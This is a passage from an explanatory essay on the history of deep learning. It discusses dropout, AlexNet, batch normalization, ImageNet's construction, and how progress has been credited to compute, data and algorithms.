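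Suppose two hidden units contribute 2 and 4 to the total input of an output unit. During training, dropout turns each hidden unit off half the time, so the output unit is equally likely to receive 0, 2, 4 or 6, and the average is 3. After training, both units stay on with their weights halved, and the output unit receives 1 + 2, which is also 3. The finished network therefore behaves roughly like the average of a huge number of smaller networks that share their weights.

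People had averaged separately trained networks in the 1990s, and in 1990 the psychologist Stephen Hanson had proposed a learning rule that added random noise to the weights. Another way to limit overfitting was Simard's tangent prop, which LeCun described to Mitchell. It penalizes a network if its output changes when the input is slightly shifted or rotated. It helped convolutional networks a little and plain networks quite a lot. But it works only if the designer knows which changes the network should ignore, whereas dropout needs no knowledge of the task.

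On MNIST, the best published plain network without deformed images or pretraining had made 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also switching off a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. The result on photographs was more important. The best earlier system, built on hand-designed features, misclassified 45.7% of the test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest. A convolutional network much like AlexNet misclassified 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it.

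On the same hardware and the same photographs, the network was slightly worse than its rivals without dropout and clearly better with it. Hinton later counted better ways of limiting overfitting among the "little problems", but his own group's experiment suggests that a large network was not worth having in 2012 without dropout, although other methods might have worked as well.

### AlexNet and its component tests

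AlexNet had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with rectified linear units throughout and dropout in the first two fully connected layers. The convolutional layers did about 90% of the arithmetic but contained about 4% of the 60 million weights. The network was too large for the memory of a single graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two, which exchanged data only at certain layers. They trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and varied the colours.

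AlexNet also used local normalization, which reduces a unit's output when units for other features are strongly active at the same position. Its pooling layers shrank each feature map by keeping only the largest output in each small patch, and the patches overlapped. The table shows the effects Krizhevsky and colleagues reported. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its five best guesses are all wrong.

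| Change | Effect on top-1 error | Effect on top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two processors, instead of one with half as many filters | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Local normalization | −1.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| Varying the colours of training images | more than −1 point | not reported |
| Removing any one of the middle layers | about +2 points | not reported |

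The winning entry in the 2012 contest averaged several networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Local normalization and overlapping pooling together lowered top-5 error by 1.5 points, so AlexNet would have won easily without either.

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no figure for dropout's benefit in this paper, but wrote that the network overfitted substantially without it and that it roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. Like training on deformed images, dropout uses extra computation to get more out of the same labelled examples, so it is less practical for someone whose computer is already too slow.

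They left out pretraining for simplicity, though they expected it to help. They wrote that the network's size was limited by the available memory and by how long they were willing to wait, and that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results. That forecast was largely right for the following years, but they made it when they already had a training method that worked.

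### Batch normalization and residual connections

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, published their method three years after AlexNet, so the revival of neural networks did not depend on it. Programs usually train on small batches of examples. For every unit, batch normalization takes the total inputs x over one batch and rescales them:

x̂ = (x − mean) / √variance

y = γ × x̂ + β

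The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. Suppose a unit's totals for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the rescaled values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all the unit's weights were ten times as large, the totals would be 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the rescaled values would be the same. Badly chosen starting weights therefore do much less harm.

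LeCun and his co-authors advised in 1998 that a network's inputs should have a mean of zero and equal variances. Ioffe and Szegedy extended this to every layer. They tested it on ImageNet with a version of Inception that reached an accuracy of 72.2%. Inception was a Google network much deeper than AlexNet.

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
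| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization, 5 times the step size, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalization, 30 times the step size, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| As in the 2.1-million row, but with logistic units | never | 69.8% |

Batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps by more than half. The rest of the fourteen-fold reduction came from changes it made possible, such as a larger learning rate, which had made the original network's weights grow without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy also removed local normalization and dropout, and removing dropout did not increase overfitting. Without batch normalization, the version with logistic units, which is the most relevant to the history, never did better than guessing among the thousand classes.

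Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked because it stopped the inputs to each layer from drifting during training. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added drift to the inputs in a network with batch normalization, and the network still trained about as well. If Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was wrong, they were lucky that it led them to a useful method, and it took experiments to show that the method worked.

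Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also appeared in 2015. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft compared networks with and without them on ImageNet. Without them, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error rate from 27.9% to 28.5%. With them, the same change lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0%. All the networks used batch normalization, and the researchers thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why the deeper network did worse without residual connections. The connections made no difference at 18 layers, so they would hardly have mattered for a network as shallow as AlexNet.

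### Which fixes were indispensable?

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) tested components one at a time in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. They shrank the photographs to 128 pixels so that a network similar to AlexNet could train in a day, and trained every version for the same number of steps. The table shows the percentage of images each version classified correctly.

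| Units | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Tanh | 40.1% | 44.8% |
| Logistic | did not learn | 47.5% |
| Linear (no curve at all) | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Tanh units did hardly better than linear units, although even the linear network had some nonlinearity from its pooling layers. The logistic units of 1986 did slightly better with batch normalization than rectified linear units did without it. Seide and colleagues had also trained seven layers of logistic units on speech with neither fix. So a network could work without rectified linear units, but it needed some other way to keep its signals in a useful range.

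Mishkin and colleagues also varied the size of the network, which allows a rough comparison with computing power. Doubling the number of filters in every layer takes nearly four times as much arithmetic and raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3%. That gain of 6.2 points is slightly smaller than the 7.0-point difference between tanh and rectified linear units, so by this measure the new units were worth about a fourfold increase in compute, not far from the sixfold saving on CIFAR-10. Both figures are far smaller than the growth in computer speed between 1989 and 2012. However, the tanh networks might have caught up a little with more training, and nobody knows whether a wider tanh network would have gained as much.

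The value of a fix also depends on the rest of the network. Mishkin and colleagues combined several improvements that require little extra computation, including a better schedule for the step size and a mixture of two kinds of pooling. The combination raised the accuracy of the AlexNet-like network from 47.1% to 53.0%, but lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an earlier relative of the network Ioffe and Szegedy used, from 61.9% to 60.6%. Batch normalization on its own also made GoogLeNet slightly worse, probably because Mishkin and colleagues left all its other settings unchanged. Gains measured on a network from 2012 may therefore be a poor estimate of how much the same fixes would have helped one from 1990.

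The most extreme test concerned starting weights. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers of tanh units. They used no residual connections or batch normalization and did not reduce the step size during training. The deepest network correctly classified 99% of the MNIST test digits and 82% of the CIFAR-10 images.

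Their method starts from the same variance rule, but the rule controls only the average size of the signal. Random weights stretch some patterns of activity and shrink others. These effects average out in a single layer, but over many layers some patterns explode and others vanish. Xiao and colleagues instead chose orthogonal weights, which rotate every pattern without changing its size. In a network with 4,000 layers, random weights of the right variance gave an accuracy below 60% on MNIST after about 60 passes through the data. Orthogonal weights passed 60% after a single pass and reached 95% after about seven.

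They also had to put all the starting weight at the centre of each filter. When the weight was spread evenly instead, very deep networks still learned the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but did little better on new images than a network without convolution. The theory predicted this, because repeated averaging over neighbouring positions blurs the image.

So even extremely deep networks, which had seemed to require new architectures, could be trained with only the right starting weights, and faster computers could not have made up for the wrong ones. But accuracy on new images stopped improving after some tens or hundreds of layers, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably produce better networks as well as making training easier. A network with 50 layers, applied to larger feature maps, reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as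 the best tanh network they could find in the literature.

Almost every one of these techniques had a substitute. Good starting weights could replace pretraining, and batch normalization could replace careful starting weights. Batch normalization also replaced dropout in the Inception network. A deep network needed signals that neither died away nor exploded, and a large one also needed protection against overfitting. Researchers in the 1990s had methods for meeting both needs in networks of moderate size, though few people used them all together.

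### Could researchers have found the fixes in 1990?

Much of this history suggests that the main limit was a lack of ideas, or of attention to old ones. Fukushima's rectified units were published in 1969, cross-entropy for neural networks in 1988 and the rule for starting weights in 1998. A rectified linear unit even takes less computation than a logistic one, since it needs no exponential.

The opposing argument is that someone with a slow computer could have run the fixes but could not have seen how much they helped. The table gives the approximate compute for several of the experiments, calculated from network size and training length, and how long each would have taken on the processor that trained LeNet-5 in 1998.

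| Experiment | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the 1998 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's run with dropout and ReLU in the 1989 zip code network | 2 × 10^11 | 6 hours |
| Batch normalization in a small plain network on MNIST | 2 × 10^12 | 2 days |
| Glorot and Bengio's five-layer network on shapes, one run | 1.5 × 10^15 | 4 years |
| Xiao and colleagues' 10,000-layer network, one pass through MNIST | 3 × 10^16 | 75 years |
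| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | 1,300 years |

The experiments that take the least computing are also the least informative. Karpathy saw no substantial gain from rectified linear units alone in the 1989 network, and the improvement from adding dropout could have been chance. The better starting weights prevented only 12 errors per 10,000 digits on MNIST. A researcher who tried them in 1998 might well have decided they made no difference, because the large gains appeared on harder tasks that took years of computing.

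The batch normalization experiment, by contrast, took less compute than training LeNet-5 did. Ioffe and Szegedy used a network with three hidden layers of 100 logistic units, and it learned faster and ended up more accurate with normalization than without. Anyone who had thought of the method in 1998 could have seen it work in two days, though they could not have seen that it would speed up the training of a large network fourteen-fold.

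Barnett's catalogue of innovations in language models gives some support to the idea that discovery takes compute. Of the nine innovations that needed hardly any, eight are faster ways to do mathematically the same calculation, so nobody has to train a network to check that they don't harm its accuracy. The fixes of 2006 to 2015 were changes to the network or its training, and Barnett lists 14 innovations of that kind. The one that needed the least compute was AdamW, the optimizer that Karpathy also tried on the zip code network. The experiments in the original AdamW paper took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 40 times as much as training AlexNet.

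But researchers may have used whatever compute they had, since Barnett found that the compute used to introduce innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than its price fell. He expects that people with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of improvement. However, he notes that confirming that an innovation works at large scale often takes much more compute than introducing it.

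The case that computing power was the obstacle is strongest for dropout, because its decisive effect came in a network that nobody could have trained on an ordinary 1990s machine. The case is much weaker for starting weights, because the variance rule follows from a few lines of algebra and a program can check it by measuring the signals in an untrained network. One forward and backward pass over 300 images, in a network of the size Glorot and Bengio used, would have taken the 1998 processor about a quarter of an hour.

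Some researchers of the time could even have run the full test. Four of the boards the Berkeley speech group built in the 1990s could have trained Glorot and Bengio's network on shapes in about three days. The group used its boards for networks with a single hidden layer.

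## Shortage of labelled data as a rival explanation

With more computing time, a program can produce more labelled examples of simple shapes, games and handwritten digits. Nobody had a program that could do this for photographs, so people had to find and label them by hand. A shortage of labelled data, rather than slow machines, may therefore have held neural networks back.

Some researchers gave this explanation before AlexNet's success in 2012. Geman and colleagues expected in 1992 that vision would need prohibitively large training sets. LeCun wrote in his 2008 slides, *Deep Learning*, that deep networks trained only on labelled examples "don't do so well" when labels are few.

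### How large the datasets were

The table lists the main collections of labelled images in this history. Caltech-101 has about 9,000 images, but its row includes only the 30 per category that researchers usually used for training.

| Dataset | Year | Training images | Categories | Images per category | Compared with the zip codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code digits | 1989 | 7,291 | 10 | 730 | 1 |
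| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 8 times |
| Caltech-101 | 2003 | 3,030 | 101 | 30 | 0.4 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 7 times |
| ImageNet contest set | 2010 | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 1,200 | 165 times |
| All of ImageNet | 2009 onwards | 14 million | 22,000 | 640 | 1,900 times |

LeCun told Mitchell that the zip code digits had seemed a huge dataset when he arrived at Bell Labs in 1988. In his 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that labelled datasets had been hundreds of times too small. Gao's slides from the University of Waterloo give the figure as "thousands" of times.

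For photographs, "hundreds" of times is about right. AlexNet's training set was 400 times as large as Caltech-101's, though only 20 times as large as MNIST's. "Thousands" of times is right only if the whole of ImageNet is counted. Two of the networks in the winning entry of 2012 had first trained on all of it, but without them the entry's error rate would have been 16.4% instead of 15.3%, still far below the runner-up's. For speech, both figures are much too high. Microsoft's successful network of 2011 used 309 hours of recordings, just over twice the 142 hours that the Berkeley group already had in 1998.

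The contest set also had only a fifth as many images per category as MNIST, so it was larger mainly because it had more categories. All kinds of objects share edges and textures, so a network can learn something about dogs from pictures of trucks.

### What learning curves predict

A learning curve plots a program's error against the number of training examples. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, a 1993 paper from Bell Labs, modelled such curves as

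test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

where l is the number of examples and a, b and α depend on the task and the program. With more examples, the test error falls and the training error rises until both approach a. The sum of the two errors is 2a and the difference is 2b / l^α, so a few short training runs are enough to estimate all three numbers.

Suppose a network has a test error of 3.0% and a training error of 1.0% after training on 5,000 digits, and 2.5% and 1.5% after 10,000. The two errors add up to 4% both times, so a is 2%. The difference between them fell from 2% to 1% when the data doubled, so α is 1. With 40,000 digits, the difference should be 0.25% and the test error about 2.1%. More digits would never bring the test error below 2%, and further improvement would need a different network, usually a bigger one.

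Cortes and colleagues had 60,000 digits and wanted to know whether a version of LeNet with extra feature maps was worth training for three weeks on all of them. They trained it on smaller sets and extrapolated from three points, predicting that its error on the full set would be less than half that of the old network. They then did the full run, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

So the Bell Labs group, which had been "starved for training data" in 1989, was short of processor time four years later. For digits, at least, the shortage of data was easy to fix by collecting more handwriting.

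Photographs were probably harder to classify than digits. Cortes and colleagues found that on harder tasks the errors approached a higher limit, and more slowly. Theory put α between 1/2 and 1, so halving the gap between the test error and its limit would take between two times (α = 1) and four times (α = 1/2) as much data. More data also stops helping when the network is too small, as Karpathy found when he used seven times as many digits. By this model, his final error rates of 1.07% in training and 1.25% in testing imply a limit of about 1.16% for that network and training method.

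Language researchers weren't using all the text available to them. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were available online, while most researchers still compared their methods on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill chose the task of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". This task needed no hand labelling, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. They trained several methods on orders of magnitude more text than anyone had used before. Data Skeptic's *Very Large Corpora and Zipf's Law* credits the paper with popularizing the "somewhat surprising" idea that more examples were enough to improve accuracy on many language tasks.

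This surprised people, which suggests that habit was part of the problem. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros recalls that data "didn't really get much respect" and that researchers needed new algorithms to publish papers.

### How ImageNet was made

Fei-Fei Li built Caltech-101 as a doctoral student, checking pictures from Google's image search herself over a few months. In 2007, as a new professor at Princeton, she read an estimate that people recognize about 30,000 kinds of object and decided to collect pictures of nearly all of them, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

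In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe how they collected pictures by sending each category's name and synonyms to several search engines, adding words from broader categories, and translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category, but on average only about 10% of image search results were correct. According to Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, the rate was 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 1% for the fanaloka, a small mammal from Madagascar.

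People therefore had to check every candidate. Li's estimate assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates for each, three people per picture and two pictures per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

That assumes one person working without a break, and with normal working hours it comes to about 80 years. Li had planned to hire undergraduates, but in summer 2008 the group discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

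Some workers made mistakes or didn't read the definitions, so the group added a quiz on the definitions and asked several people about each picture. At least ten people voted on a first sample from each category, and a program used their votes to calculate how much to trust later ones. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so the program required more votes for Burmese cats. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly.

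Many of Li's colleagues doubted that ImageNet was worthwhile. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", and the ImageNet paper was presented only as a poster at a 2009 conference. The first contests seemed to prove the doubters right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one. Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong.

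Those two contests are good evidence that labelled data was not enough by itself. Every entrant had the same 1.2 million photographs that AlexNet used in 2012, but the methods most researchers preferred gained little from them. These methods also needed a lot of computing. When Li's group trained support vector machines on about 4.5 million pictures in 10,000 categories, the simpler kind took a year of processor time and the better kind took six, so a single run kept a cluster of computers busy for weeks. The best accuracy was 6.4%.

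### Could anyone have built it in 1995?

Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network like AlexNet in the early 1990s, even with a big enough supercomputer, because collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. Collecting all 14 million images in ImageNet would certainly have been that expensive, but AlexNet was trained on the contest set, which was less than a tenth as large. A rough calculation suggests that somebody could have made a set of that size at the time.

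There were few photographs on the web in 1995 and no search engine for them, so the group would have had to scan prints and slides, perhaps from picture agencies, which already filed them by subject. At half a minute each, scanning 1.2 million pictures would have taken 10,000 hours. Having three people check each picture for five seconds would have added 5,000 hours. Together, the scanning and checking would have taken one person seven or eight years of full-time work. At 256 by 256 pixels in colour, the pictures would have filled about 240 gigabytes. At very roughly 50 cents a megabyte, the disks would have cost $120,000. Even if finding the pictures and paying for the rights had cost several times as much as scanning them, a million or two dollars might have been enough.

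No university laboratory would have spent that much on labelled photographs, but a government agency could have. To produce AlexNet in the 1990s, the labelled data would probably have cost less than the computing. Based on the purchase price of ASCI Red, a single 25-day training run on it in 1997 would have cost about $700,000, and the fifty runs needed to design the network would have cost over $30 million.

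Professional photographs from an agency might also have been less useful, because they would probably have varied less than pictures from the whole web. Deng and colleagues averaged all the pictures in a category and found that the average was blurrier for ImageNet than for Caltech-101, because objects in ImageNet appear in more positions and against more backgrounds.

### Fast machines with few labels

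By 2008 any laboratory could train a neural network on 3,000 small photographs, so results on Caltech-101 give some idea of what neural networks could do with enough computing power and few labels. At first they did very badly. In LeCun's 2008 slides, a convolutional network trained only on the labelled images got 20% right. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009) used the heading "OUCH!" for the recognition rates on this dataset.

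The same slides from 2008 give results for NORB, a set of photographs of toys taken from many angles and in different lighting. On the larger version, with nearly 300,000 training images of five kinds of toy, a convolutional network misclassified 7.8% of the test images and a support vector machine 43.3%. On the small version, the figures were 6.0% and 11.6%. The network's lead was much greater with more examples, but the larger version's backgrounds were also more cluttered, which may have hurt the support vector machine more.

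Researchers tried to make up for the missing labels with pretraining. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues used it in a method that reached 54% accuracy on Caltech-101 and misread only 0.64% of MNIST digits. In 2009, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun passed 65% on Caltech-101 in the work that brought back rectification. But a system with hand-designed features did better, reaching over 75% according to a page from LeCun's group at NYU. It started from SIFT, a fixed formula that summarizes the directions of edges in a small patch of an image.

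These results only partly support the conclusion often drawn from them, that networks needed more labels, because accuracy rose from 20% to over 65% with no extra labels. Pretraining was not the main reason for the rise, since Jarrett and colleagues had reached almost 63% even with random, untrained filters. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), written in 2011, mentioned recent results suggesting that pretraining added little once a network had the right kind of units. Much of what LeCun had blamed on a lack of labels in 2008 therefore came from the design of the network. The remaining gap of about ten points between learned and hand-designed features is better evidence of a shortage of labels, since a network has to learn from examples what the designers of SIFT already knew.

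Hinton's group in Toronto had a similar shortage. Hinton's *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters* describes a network with about 100 million weights that took only a few days to train on a graphics processor, using far fewer than a million labels. One of his sources was a set of 80 million tiny pictures from the web, which had no reliable labels. Krizhevsky (2009) had people label 60,000 of them, which became CIFAR-10. By about 2009, then, some researchers working with photographs had enough computing power to train on more labelled data than they had.

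### A comparison of six breakthroughs

Alexander Wissner-Gross made the general case for data in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016. He compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the dataset in six famous successes.

| Success | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
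| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of data had delayed many breakthroughs, and that useful algorithms may sit unused in old papers until somebody assembles the right dataset.

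He compared only six cases, chosen from the most publicized successes. He left out datasets that led to nothing, so the comparison can't show how often a new dataset is followed by a breakthrough. Some of the cases are doubtful. He describes the speech system of 1994 as human-level, but four years later the best systems still got about one word in eight wrong on broadcast news. Deep Blue depended on special chips that searched enormous numbers of positions, and Moravec used computer chess as his best example of the value of hardware. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games that a program can play as often as its computing time allows, so it is closer to TD-Gammon's self-play than to ImageNet.

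Wissner-Gross also measured the two ages differently, dating each algorithm from its earliest ancestor but each dataset from the version used. GoogLeNet was a convolutional network, an idea from 1989, but it also used dropout, which appeared in 2012. If he had dated the algorithm by its newest essential part, it would have been two years old, younger than ImageNet. He did not include the age of the hardware. Researchers nearly always use recent computers, so hardware would probably have been as new as the data, and the same reasoning would have made it a limiting factor too.

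### How cheap computing produced the data

In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether hardware speed determines how fast anyone acquires terabytes of knowledge. For photographs it largely did, but most of the hardware belonged to people other than the researchers. Millions of people bought digital cameras and put their pictures online, and by 2009 the website Flickr alone had more than 3 billion. Search engines needed huge numbers of cheap computers to index these pictures, and the 49,000 workers who checked them also needed computers.

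Defenders of the compute-bottleneck thesis can fairly count ImageNet as a product of cheaper computing, but this does not support the claim that more powerful machines alone would have been enough. Moravec's argument was about the power of the machines that AI researchers used, and a researcher given the ASCI Red supercomputer in 1997 would still have had no labelled photographs to train on.

Slow computers also gave people little reason to collect data. The processor that trained LeNet-5 would have needed about 14 years to make one of AlexNet's 90 passes through its training set. If an agency had paid for a million labelled photographs in 1995, hardly anyone could have used them.

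The effects of labelled data and computing power are easiest to separate where one became available well before the other. The Switchboard recordings of telephone speech first came out in the early 1990s, but networks succeeded with them only once researchers had graphics processors, so a lack of computing power probably held those networks back more than a lack of data did. For photographs, the two became available close together. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the graphics cards used to train AlexNet went on sale in late 2010.

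An experiment could separate the effects of data and computing power by combining the data of one period with the computing power of the other. Cireşan and colleagues came close to combining early data with later computing power when they trained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 on graphics processors, using slightly fewer labelled images than the 1990s dataset MNIST contains. The networks did well, but the task was limited to very small pictures of ten kinds of object.

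The other half would use ImageNet's labels with the computing power of 1998. Training AlexNet on one photograph once takes about 4.5 billion operations, so the computation used to train LeNet-5 would have covered about 560 photographs. With the same amount of computation, a network the size of LeNet-5 could have made one pass through all 1.2 million photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody seems to have published that run, although Karpathy's laptop could probably finish it in about an hour. If the network did badly, as seems likely, a million labelled photographs would have been of little use to an ordinary laboratory in 1998.

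## Dividing the credit between compute, data and algorithms

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of the progress in neural networks came from compute, from data and from better algorithms. Nearly all of their estimates cover the years since 2012. The difficulties in dividing the credit are easiest to see in a small case like Karpathy's retrained digit reader, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

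### Sharing out the gains in Karpathy's network

Karpathy trained the 1989 network with old and new methods, on a small and a large set of digits. The test errors were:

| | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| New methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Together, the new methods and the extra data lowered the error by 2.84 percentage points. If the methods are counted first, they account for 2.50 points and the data for 0.34. If the data is counted first, it accounts for 1.35 points and the methods for 1.49. The methods therefore account for 88% or 52% of the improvement, depending on the order.

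The usual way out is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members. It is the average gain from adding a factor, over all possible orders:

methods = (2.50 + 1.49) / 2 = 2.00 points

data = (0.34 + 1.35) / 2 = 0.85 points

This average gives methods about 70% of the credit and data 30%. The shares always add up to the whole, and two factors that always contribute equally get equal shares. But the average is a convention for splitting a joint gain, and it doesn't predict what either factor would have achieved in other circumstances.

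Karpathy's improved runs also used more training, a third factor that his figures don't separate from the other two. Counting repeats, the network processed 3.5 times as many digits in the run with new methods as in the original run, and 30 times as many in the run with more data. Extra passes alone did little for the original recipe. But if neither the new methods nor the new data would have helped at all without them, compute would still get more than half the credit. Averaged over the six possible orders of adding the three factors, its share would be about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for methods and 0.3 for data. If the extra passes were unnecessary, compute would get no credit. The right figure is somewhere in between, and finding it would take runs that Karpathy did not report.

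### Reading algorithmic progress from the date

Nobody has trained every historical network with every combination of compute and data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a formula to published ImageNet results, using a dataset built on 124 vision models. With their estimates filled in, it is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

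D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, close to its actual score. With ten times the compute in the same year, the formula gives 66%. With AlexNet's compute and data but the methods of 2015, it gives 69%, so three years of progress raised the score somewhat more than a tenfold increase in compute would have.

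The date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from the amount of arithmetic and the number of images. That includes network designs, software and accumulated know-how. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Anything the formula gets wrong about compute or data can also end up in the date effect.

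Erdil and Besiroglu then took pairs of well-known networks and used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from one to the other between compute, data and algorithms. In the table, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 are convolutional networks with residual connections, BiT-L is a larger network of similar design trained on far more photographs, and ViT-e is a transformer for images.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
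|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" concluded that algorithms had mattered roughly as much as compute, more in the early years and less later. Shapley values give credit only to factors that changed, so data gets none for the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Both networks trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, and neither would have worked without them. The number of labelled training images grew 165-fold between 1989 and 2012, so data would surely get a larger share of the credit for that period than it does in most rows of this table.

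Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of ten at the slow end of that interval and by a factor of two million at the fast end. The dataset had few early networks, several quite different sets of coefficients fitted it almost equally well, and Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that the pace was constant.

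They also found that newer algorithms mostly saved compute and did little to reduce the number of labelled images needed. That may not hold for earlier years. AlexNet already used dropout and altered training images, both of which help a network learn from limited labelled data, so their contribution can't be measured in a series that begins with AlexNet.

### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

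A more direct method is to fix a level of performance and measure the least compute needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained modern versions of well-known networks on ImageNet and stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, which meant including the right answer in its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

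EfficientNet-b0, the network that needed the least computation, made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and did half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed eleven times fewer passes, so it used about a quarter of the computation in total. Hernandez and Brown credited batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections, automated design and a better choice of network size. They did not measure how much each contributed, but they could not get one of the networks to learn without batch normalization.

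Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithms then account for 61% of the fall in the cost of matching AlexNet's performance. But between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold while algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, which gives algorithms only 20% of the credit. Both percentages can be right, because the first is about the cost of achieving an old result and the second is about how the largest systems advanced.

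The 44-fold figure is also sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Changing the newer networks' step sizes more smoothly during training often improved their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 5.4 months for 84% and less than one month for 88%, because an old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high accuracy, or may never reach it.

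The method's main gap for the history before 2012 is that it starts from the first network to reach a given standard, so it can't measure how much compute AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suspected that such first-time savings are the larger part of algorithmic progress. They guessed, for example, that scaling up DeepMind's early Atari player to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo did.

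### Improvements that are worth more on larger machines

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for large language models by the same factor as for small ones. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Newer component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
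| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 times |
| A newer schedule for the step size | under 1.05 times |

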